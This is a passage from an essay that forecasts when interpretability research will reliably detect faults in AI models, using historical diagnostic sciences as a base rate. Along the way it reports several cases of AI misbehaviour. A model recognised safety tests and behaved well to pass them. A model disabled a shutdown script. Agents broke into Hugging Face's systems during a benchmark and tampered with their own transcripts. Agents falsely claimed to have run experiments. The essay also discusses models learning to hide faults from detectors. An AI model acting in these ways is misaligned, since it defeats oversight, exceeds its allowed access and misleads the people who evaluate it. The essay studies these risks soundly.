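Aircraft engineers could take a wing apart and count the cracks that inspectors had missed. Researchers cannot count a language model's faults this way, because a fault is a tendency to do something wrong in circumstances that may not have arisen yet. If a detector finds nothing, researchers cannot tell whether the model is sound or the detector missed a fault, since nobody has a list of the model's true faults to check against.

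Researchers can get around this by planting faults for auditors to find, but a convincing test needs many of them. The US Air Force's standard for crack inspection requires a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, shown with 95 per cent confidence. An inspector who finds exactly 90 per cent of cracks has a 0.9ⁿ chance of finding n in a row, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 29. To meet that standard, auditors would have to find 29 planted faults out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if they missed one. The auditing game had only one planted fault. Even a perfect score would apply only to faults like the planted ones, and nobody knows how closely those resemble the faults that ordinary training produces.

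A model may also hide the fault during the test. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising the tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. A team under Jack Lindsey subtracted the direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. This is among the most useful results in interpretability, since the ordinary tests had stopped working. But the subtraction only partly solved the problem, so 8 per cent is not the true rate either.

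The result is compatible with the failures Donnelly and colleagues found, because steering along a direction can shift a model's average behaviour even if that direction does not reliably indicate whether the model recognised a particular prompt as a test.

### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that completely reverse-engineering models was no longer its main goal. The team had found useful applications, but all of them relied on a very incomplete understanding of models, and near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach. Introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, Robert Wiblin says that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

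The team now starts from a measurable task connected to safety and tries the easiest method first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers diagnosed the fault without examining the model's internals. They read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

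One critic commented on the post that important discoveries rarely start from a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what theirs would lead to. The history of metal fatigue supports this. Aircraft inspection came to depend on Griffith's theory of cracks, which would have failed the check for progress that the team suggests making after two weeks. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

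Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change for somewhat different reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable parts. Over the past year, it had moved towards work likely to help safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey argues that the need for such work has become more urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down; he does not describe the old aim as a failure. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

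These changes make a full explanation of a model less likely soon, because two of the leading teams now put less effort into it. But the changes may bring detection closer, because Anthropic's team is now working on monitors that read a model's internal values while it runs, and on measuring how well those monitors work.

### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic also uses interpretability after something has gone wrong, to try to learn what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which circumstances drove its decision. Lindsey lists incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team contributed to Anthropic's reports on several cybersecurity incidents and on an incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

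Other investigators have worked without such tools. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own reasoning. The agents had tampered with roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

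Henry goes too far in concluding that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. He quotes Google DeepMind's statement that most existing techniques struggle with large models acting over long periods, so reading the model might have revealed little.

In either case, investigators already knew that a fault existed. An engineer who examines a broken axle may learn why it broke, but this doesn't show that an inspector could have found the crack beforehand. Studying incidents can therefore help explain faults without showing that they could have been detected. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that auditing models "is starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques, such as those based on interpretability.

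### Are neurons already understandable?

In October 2026, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, argued that the field was wrong to give up on neurons. He now thinks nothing in the network reads the car signal back out of the dog neurons, so the circuit never showed superposition. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both share. He blames design flaws in InceptionV1 for much of the confusion, and reports that after ordinary improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret.

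Cammarata also examined a language model, Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and estimates that about 90 per cent of these have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, during training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how strong a response must be to count and on what counts as one job.

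In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who include Cammarata's co-authors, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron responses in the expert layers of another Qwen model, and its error rose by only 2.9 per cent. An AI judge that had read a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron seems to mix concepts because it is activated by text about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

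Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports three critical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the state of the field.

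Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label describes what one neuron responds to or adds, while a model's behaviour depends on how many neurons combine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the increase in error to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3 per cent of those 286,000 were not understood, more than 8,500 neurons would remain unexplained for a single token, and an investigator would still have to work out what the understood neurons do together.

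The 95 per cent accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because if a neuron responds to Colorado, a judge can reject most random passages simply because they do not mention Colorado. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that reverse-engineering was meant to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which is a much harder test. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The neuron results are good news mainly because they may let researchers study a network without first training a second one, but none of them gives a rate of missed faults.

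### Scores as of December 2026

Interpretability passes the test for reproduction. Researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model, strengthen or weaken a behaviour by steering, and measure the change. Outsiders can repeat some of the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, for instance, reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

AI interpretability does not yet pass the test for explanation. Specialists have good accounts of single behaviours, such as how a small model closes a quotation, but they still disagree about whether neurons or features are the right parts to study. They can use descriptions of neurons to predict when a neuron will respond, but not how often the model will make a particular kind of error.

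In its ability to detect faults, AI interpretability in 2026 resembles boiler inspection in 1852. Auditors have found faults in working models that ordinary tests had missed, but nobody knows how many faults the auditors miss. Every leading AI company has a team that studies what its models are doing, and Anthropic uses internal methods in its pre-release audits. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that this is not yet standard across the industry.

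Each lag in the table starts in 2020, the middle of the three starting dates used for the base rate. Starting in 2012 would add eight years to each lag, and starting in 2022 would subtract two.

| Marker | Large language models, from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Reproduction | By 2025, planted goals and steering with measured effects (at most 5 years) |
| Explanation | Single behaviours only (censored, more than 6 years) |
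| Prediction | Responses of neurons, but not rates of error (censored, more than 6 years) |
| Detection | Some hidden faults found, but no known rate of misses (censored, more than 6 years) |
| Routine use | Audits at some companies, but no common practice (censored, more than 6 years) |

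## Adjusting the base rate for AI

Using the base rate means assuming that AI is typical of a class that includes boilers, wings and lithium. AI differs from most of that class in ways that could shorten or lengthen the lag, and a forecaster can adjust for these differences. But adjusting can bring back the optimism that a base rate is supposed to correct, because almost anyone can think of a reason why their own case is special. A forecaster should therefore adjust mainly for factors that affected the historical lags, and set the size of each adjustment before calculating the result.

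### Instruments and experiments

Good instruments shortened several of the lags. Richard Whitcomb found the area rule about two years after getting a wind tunnel that worked near the speed of sound. Pharmacologists, by contrast, could not see the shape of the enzyme that aspirin blocks until 1994.

AI researchers have better access to what they study than researchers in any earlier diagnostic science had. They can record everything inside a network, change any single value, and run the same prompt again. A doctor can't rerun a patient's illness with one thing changed. Simon and colleagues add that the equations governing training are fully known, whereas scientists who study other complex systems often have to infer the equations.

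This advantage is largest inside AI companies. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of most leading models, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside knows whether Goodfire's findings about readable neurons apply to models with secret designs. Experiments on a small model are cheap, but few organisations could afford to retrain a leading model to test one hypothesis.

Lift, flutter and high-speed flight give a rough idea of how much good experiments help. Between the fourth and twenty-fourth years of use, these three cases spent a combined 33 years without prediction, and two of them achieved it. That is about 6 per cent a year, or 2.3 times the rate for all fifteen cases, although two successes are very little evidence.

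### Complexity and the prospects for a theory

Lags were longer because of the complexity of the systems being studied. Engineers could explain the delay in a telegraph cable with two quantities, resistance and capacitance. A drug acts on a body with thousands of interacting proteins, and none of the three drugs reached prediction in its first 50 years. A large neural network is closer in complexity to the body than to the cable.

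Simon and colleagues accept that complexity is the main obstacle but argue that it conceals regularities. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks are easier to analyse if theorists treat their layers as infinitely wide, much as physicists treat a gas as having infinitely many molecules. As models grow, their error falls according to simple formulas, which developers already use to allocate computing power. Theorists have also learned to separate the effects of some training settings, so developers can tune a setting on a small model and transfer it to a large one. Networks with different designs also often learn similar internal patterns.

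This is good evidence that a theory of training is coming, but weaker evidence that anyone will be able to diagnose a trained model. Simon and colleagues prioritize accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal needs to find the rare prompt that triggers it, which hardly affects the average. The theory could still help indirectly by identifying the variables that matter. Irwin did this for aircraft inspectors when he showed that they mostly needed to know a crack's length and the stress around it.

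### Could practice stay ahead of theory for good?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues by contradiction that for large language models (LLMs), practice comes before theory and "may permanently outpace it". If people could fully explain an LLM, some set of readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that AI researchers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if–then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than LLMs, so Cheng concludes that no readable rules can capture everything an LLM does, and that its most valuable abilities are the ones nobody can explain.

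The weak step is the comparison with expert systems. Their failure shows that specialists could not state enough of what they knew. Rules extracted from a trained network could include things that no specialist had put into words, so that failure does not show that every possible set of rules would fail. Cheng replies that the problem is the form of the rules, not their number. In butchery, for example, the best angle for the knife depends on the force, which depends on the depth of the cut, which depends on the angle. On this view, separate rules cannot capture variables that all depend on each other continuously. But the speed of the air at each point around a wing also depends on its speed everywhere else, and Kutta still found a short formula for lift.

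Cheng also cites a more solid result, another paper's proof that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. This rules out an explanation that is both simple and complete, but a diagnostic science can do without one. Aircraft inspectors cannot account for every grain of metal in a wing, but they need to know only which cracks are dangerous and how many they miss. Pharmacologists can predict the potency of anaesthetics, although they still cannot fully explain how the drugs work. Cheng largely agrees, and wants interpretability researchers to concentrate on the most dangerous blind spots. If Cheng is right, the lag to explanation may never end, but researchers could still achieve prediction and detection.

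### Disasters, money and law

Governments paid for much of the research on boilers, ships and airliners after disasters that everyone could see. AI incidents now create similar pressure for research. Lindsey writes that models' attacks on real computer systems have created a growing need to find and publicly explain the causes of such behaviour. The pressure is less consistent than it was for boilers, because a model may mislead a user without anyone noticing.

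Investment also points to a shorter lag. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment (making models behave as intended), security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These fields are much broader than interpretability, so the effect on the lag is uncertain.

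Legal pressure has so far consisted mostly of proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, which may narrow the gap in access between companies and outsiders. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports that power but expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

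The steamboat law of 1838 had the same weakness, because it required inspections without giving inspectors any criteria. The US Air Force's 1974 standard for cracks in aircraft is a better model, because it gave manufacturers a reason to measure how many cracks their inspectors missed. A rule that gave AI developers a similar reason to measure what their audits miss could shorten the lag to detection, but a rule that only requires an audit might not.

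### How much AI labour could speed up the work

Unlike boilers or drugs, AI models now do part of the research on their own technology. This is the strongest reason to expect a shorter lag. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believe that much of the acceleration comes from AI. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, writes that AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He adds that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human help but may soon be able to.

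Fast labour helps only with the part of the work it can do. Let s be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by the time it used to take, and let f be how many times faster that part becomes. A year's work then takes (1 − s) + s/f years, and so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

If 70 per cent of the work runs 20 times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.30 + 0.035), or about 3, and a 30-year lag becomes about 10 years. Even if that 70 per cent took no time, the rest would take nine years.

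| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up at 20 times faster | A 30-year lag becomes | With instant AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 23 years | 22.5 years |
| 50% | 1.9 | 16 years | 15 years |
| 70% | 3.0 | 10 years | 9 years |
| 90% | 6.9 | 4 years | 3 years |

The share matters far more than the speed. The shares themselves are assumptions, chosen to show how the result changes.

Interpretability researchers already use models to describe neurons, test the descriptions and audit other models. tsogt's *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* argues that researchers should go further because weaker models can interpret stronger ones. The argument relies on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. If the argument is correct, auditors could use an older model they trust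 to examine a newer one they do not.

Checking the results is the likely bottleneck. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents MechEvalAgent, a system that checks whether an automated study followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. The talk also describes agents that claimed to have run ablations (switching off part of a network to see what changes) when the code showed otherwise. The speaker argues that automation will not advance the field unless researchers also automate evaluation, and that they don't yet have tools for evaluating the evaluators.

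AI-written software proofs avoided this problem because a small, trusted program rejects every faulty proof. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts progress in interpretability provided that computers can verify the results there too, but warns that simple automation may work only for safety problems with clearly specified goals.

*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, suggests that a good explanation is one that enables an expert to notice when the model is wrong. Its example is a family doctor who receives a model's prediction along with an account of what produced it. Researchers could score explanations by mixing known errors into the predictions and counting how many the doctors catch. This would measure how often doctors miss errors, but their reviews would take time that AI cannot shorten.

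Checking for faulty automated studies would slow research more than the loss of their output. If half of all automated studies were useless, the effective speed of the automated work would fall from 20 times human speed to 10, but the overall speed-up in the 70 per cent example would fall only from 3.0 to 2.7. If people instead had to recheck so much that their share of the work rose from 30 to 40 per cent, the speed-up would fall to 2.3.

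### A faster and less readable object of study

The human body hardly changes from one generation of pharmacologists to the next, but AI developers keep replacing the models that interpretability researchers study. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, an improvement that used to take a year now takes about six months, so researchers have half as long to study a model before a comparably better one replaces it. The estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks, so the pace may differ elsewhere.

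AI labour also contributes to this acceleration. If it speeds up model-building and interpretability equally, the lag gets shorter in years, but just as many new models arrive during it.

New designs can also make old findings obsolete. testingthewaters expects at least some of Goodfire's work to carry over to commercial models, perhaps until developers adopt fully recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves. Thin, swept wings similarly made flutter harder to predict again, some twenty years after Theodorsen's formula.

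The newest models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This increases the demand for methods that read a model's internal values, but removes one of the easiest ways to check those methods.

Models could also learn to conceal their faults, something cracks cannot do. If developers penalise a model during training whenever a detector raises an alarm, the training algorithm favours any weights that avoid the alarm, including weights that produce the same bad behaviour through internal values the detector does not read. Cheng expects alignment to become less reliable as models get stronger, because a capable enough model can learn to appear aligned. Developers can reduce the risk by reserving some detectors for audits, but then they cannot train the model with some of their best tools.

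### Slowing the technology

The gap between a technology and its diagnostic science also narrows if the technology slows down. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for improving models more slowly so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". On 30 November, Amodei announced first steps. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model, called pretraining, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few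 months apart.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety researchers can use the new model immediately, so the wait should favour interpretability slightly over model-building. Amodei's proposed law would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain.

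| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones |

A six-week delay shrinks to a few days because the company's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes six more generations of Claude, over which the waits would total only 84 days.

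At the base rate of 2.6 per cent a year, an extra six weeks adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance that prediction arrives in time, and an extra five months adds about one point. Six weeks may be enough to improve the security of a model's weights, one of Amodei's stated purposes, but it is very little time to develop a science.

Lifland believes that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The historical lags support Lifland's view that researchers are likely to need many years, but they are not evidence about whether a long pause is politically possible.

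### Low, middle and high estimates

One way to combine these factors is to turn each into a multiplier on the historical rate of success. If p is the unadjusted chance of reaching prediction within some period, and k is the product of the multipliers, the adjusted chance is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because at k times the rate, each year counts as k years. The unadjusted range for p was 5 to 20 per cent by the end of 2031 and 15 to 30 per cent by the end of 2036.

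| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good experiments, set against complexity | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI labour (share of work done 20 times faster) | 1.3 (25%) | 1.9 (50%) | 3.0 (70%) |
| Share of findings that still apply to new models | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Combined multiplier, k | 0.33 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Chance of prediction by the end of 2031 | 2–7% | 6–25% | 22–66% |
| Chance of prediction by the end of 2036 | 5–11% | 19–36% | 54–82% |

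The high value for experiments is slightly below the 2.3 from aerodynamics. The low value rests on a guess that AI resembles a drug more than a wing, and the middle value assumes that the ease of experimenting on AI and its complexity cancel out. The shares of findings that still hold when the model changes are also guesses, since nobody has measured them. Disasters, money and legal pressure have no multiplier because many of the historical technologies had them too.

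The low and high cases each require three assumptions to be wrong in the same direction, so they are less likely than the middle one. The middle estimate is only a little above the unadjusted range because the turnover of models cancels most of the gain from AI labour. If developers slowed down enough for every finding to remain useful, the middle estimate for 2036 would rise to 27–49 per cent. A delay of a few weeks would have a much smaller effect.

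The most important disagreement is about how much of the work AI will do. If AI did 90 per cent of it 20 times faster, the middle estimate for 2036 would be 53–81 per cent, about the same as the high estimate. This much automation is conceivable, since METR's researchers already credit AI with much of Anthropic's faster progress, but it would require a reliable way to check explanations without people.

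All these figures are for prediction. In the two cases where we have both dates, detection came 10 and 13 years after prediction. At the middle rate, those gaps would shrink to about 8 and 10 years, so even if prediction arrived in 2031, detection would probably not follow until around 2040.

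## Judging published forecasts for interpretability

Published forecasts for interpretability rarely specify a marker, so a forecaster first has to work out which marker each one corresponds to. The table gives the chance of reaching prediction, the third marker, by the dates in these forecasts. The unadjusted column applies the historical rate of 2.6 per cent a year from December 2026. The other columns multiply that rate by 0.33, 1.3 and 4.8, the low, middle and high adjustments for AI.

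| Date | Unadjusted | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| End of 2028 | 5% | 2% | 7% | 22% |
| April 2030 | 9% | 3% | 11% | 35% |
| April 2035 | 20% | 7% | 25% | 65% |
| End of 2035 | 21% | 7% | 26% | 68% |

Most of the forecasts are about detection, which tends to come later than prediction, so for them the table's figures are probably too generous.

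### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

In April 2025 Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, that is, between April 2030 and April 2035. He wanted a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI scan, to find a problem, treat it and scan again. The forecast is about detecting problems, but Amodei did not say how high the probability of detection had to be.

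His evidence was the speed of recent work. A year earlier, nobody could trace a model's steps from prompt to answer or identify millions of its concepts. By the time he wrote, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent.

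Suppose a strong bet means a probability of at least 80 per cent. The unadjusted chance of prediction by April 2035 is 20 per cent, so the multiplier k needed to raise it to 80 per cent is

k = ln(1 − 0.80) / ln(1 − 0.20) ≈ 7

For April 2030, k would have to be about 18. Both values are above the high estimate of 4.8, and both are for prediction, the easier marker. Amodei's bet could still succeed if a useful instrument arrives before the theory, as sometimes happens. He also sees unpublished results. But he was trying to attract researchers to interpretability, and his company hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it.

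Even if Amodei's forecast for interpretability proves right, his "MRI" could come too late by his own dates. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before the MRI. He suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but even the full lead would be shorter than the three-year minimum gap.

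### Anthropic's goal for 2027

The same essay announced a much earlier target, which also concerns detection. By 2027, Anthropic wanted to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The unadjusted chance of reaching even prediction by the end of 2027 is 3 per cent, and the high estimate is 12 per cent.

The goal's difficulty depends on the word "most", which literally means more than half. An auditor who finds exactly half of all faults has a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of finding five out of five, so finding all five planted faults would show a rate above one half with 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic might manage that in 2027. But "reliably" suggests a much higher rate, and "model problems" should include those that nobody planted.

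Anthropic's later plans are less specific about interpretability. In May 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, included an alignment goal due by 1 October, which was to use interpretability findings when assessing models and to test the company's methods on intentionally misaligned ones. On 19 October, Anthropic retired the goal in that form while it considers which alignment goals work best. It reported that every recent system card (the safety report published with a new model) contains interpretability evidence. It had also tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than intended. The revised roadmap neither repeats nor withdraws the 2027 target, and its current goals include no target for interpretability.

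Lindsey's December 2026 plan for Anthropic's interpretability team covers roughly the same period, but research can help safety long before it detects most problems.

Amodei still considers interpretability important. Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei's September essay on slowing AI names interpretability as one of four areas that would benefit from extra time. In November, Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. With at most 13 months left, the 2027 goal looks achievable only on the literal reading.

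### Is the lack of understanding unprecedented?

If people's ignorance of how AI works were "essentially unprecedented", as Amodei wrote, nobody would have seen a science close such a gap before. Forecasters would then have no similar cases to take a base rate from, and readers would have less reason to trust a forecast of five to ten years.

The claim is false if it is about theory, as steam engines and anaesthetics show. It is also false if it is about hidden faults, since railway companies ran trains on axles whose cracks they could not find.

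The best reply is that AI systems are trained rather than designed part by part, so their makers, unlike Watt with his steam engine, do not know what each part is for. Faults are harder to find because an inspector has no design to compare the system with.

But there are also precedents in Amodei's comparison. He likens training a model to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, and people bred crops and brewed beer for thousands of years before they knew about genes or microbes. In a footnote he lists other systems people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain. Drugs are the closest precedent among the historical cases.

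AI's combination of features seems new. Neither yeast nor lithium can write software, recognise a safety test or break into another company's computers, and neither changes substantially several times a year. These differences are reasons to adjust the base rate and widen the range around it, but not to discard it.

### A path to 2035 in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. In the scenario, AIs improve mechanistic interpretability until, in 2035, it is significantly better than observing a model's behavior. Researchers can then often tell whether a model is lying and can sometimes trace the reasons for a decision.

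The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed forecast if 2035 passes without such tools. According to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the group gives the plan or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. A consultant on the project advised removing every date after the agreement, because the pace from then on would depend on unpredictable factors such as the speed of alignment research.

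The 2035 milestone is also less demanding than detection, because a method can beat ordinary observation and still miss many faults, and the word "often" does not specify a miss rate. The unadjusted chance of prediction by the end of 2035 is 21 per cent, and the middle estimate is 26 per cent. The scenario therefore needs faster progress than the historical cases suggest, but not drastically faster.

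Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough to solve alignment if humans alone did the research. He thinks a few years could suffice with a vast number of AI researchers working at 100 times human speed, provided that they were aligned and not deceiving anyone. Developers would need to establish that first, and interpretability is one of the tools they would use. The plan deals with this partly by having independently trained AIs monitor each other, but using AIs to speed up interpretability research still requires trusting them, and interpretability methods cannot yet justify that trust.

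Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and he points out that a misaligned model could hide a fault until hiding it no longer mattered. Without quick feedback on such faults, developers cannot simply correct them one by one.

### The objection from a young field

One critic objected in July 2026 that the 2035 date was much too late. The term "mechanistic interpretability" dates only from 2020, and for several years only a handful of people worked on it. 2035 was still nine years away, longer than the field had existed. The critic thought that most of the field's progress had come in the previous three years, as more people joined, and expected the next three to bring 1.5 to 6 times as much progress as its whole history, or 4 to 80 times as much with help from AI.

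If the field is six years old, 1.5 times its past progress roughly equals nine years of progress at the old average pace, and 80 times equals 480 years. The calculation assumes that each of those years has the historical 2.6 per cent chance of bringing prediction.

| Progress in three years, relative to the field's history | Years at the old pace | Chance of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 | 21% |
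| 6 times | 36 | 61% |
| 4 times, with AI | 24 | 47% |
| 80 times, with AI | 480 | Almost 100% |

These chances are probably too high. The fields that study cracks and flight also started with a few people and then grew, so the historical rate already includes some growth, which the calculation counts twice. More importantly, multiples of past progress do not show how much further researchers have to go. Eighty times as many labelled features would not give researchers a miss rate, just as eighty times as many broken axles would not have given Wöhler a theory of cracks. The range from 4 to 80 is also so wide that the estimate is consistent with almost any date.

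The critic's other argument is stronger. In the scenario, only half of American citizens still have jobs in 2033, two years before interpretability becomes very useful. AI that can replace so many workers ought to speed up this research first. A possible reply is that checking explanations may take longer than producing them, which is also why the middle estimate for AI labour is so modest. Another participant found the objection reasonable but was somewhat less optimistic. If events followed the scenario, this participant expected methods that look inside models to be modestly useful in 2029 and very useful in 2035.

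### Nanda's doubts about high reliability

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2025 that he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. He used to think interpretability had a low chance of being incredibly important, but now thinks it has a high chance of being moderately important. He thinks a moderately reliable way to detect deceptive AI would still be very useful as one of several safeguards.

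Nanda gives no year, but he doubts that interpretability will achieve either full explanation or highly reliable detection. One reason is that a model's deception could be located in whatever part people do not understand, even if that part is only 1 per cent of the model. Developers might respond by running only the part they do understand. That would work only if their account were complete enough to do the model's job, and an imperfect account could still include the deception without anyone noticing.

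Another reason is that several explanations can fit the same result. In one well-known experiment, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, it gave train directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have changed a stored fact. Later work suggested that they had only added a new record strong enough to override the old one. If a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer Rome. Dating "explanation" from the original experiment would therefore have been premature.

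Wiblin suggests that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people muddle through. The US Air Force asked for a similar figure, but its contractors had to demonstrate it on real cracks. The figure is also less reassuring if the scan always misses the same tenth of concepts, because repeating the scan would not find them. Much higher reliability would be very hard to demonstrate. Auditors would have to find about 3,000 planted faults without missing one to show with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 999 in 1,000, compared with only 29 to show that they catch at least 90 per cent.

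The historical record supports Nanda's caution about the next ten years. It provides little evidence for or against his deeper doubt, which concerns today's methods and makes an exception for what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

### Hendrycks, Yudkowsky and Soares

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that years of work had produced little insight into how models behave, because neural networks are complex systems that people cannot understand by taking them apart. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of an enormous model.

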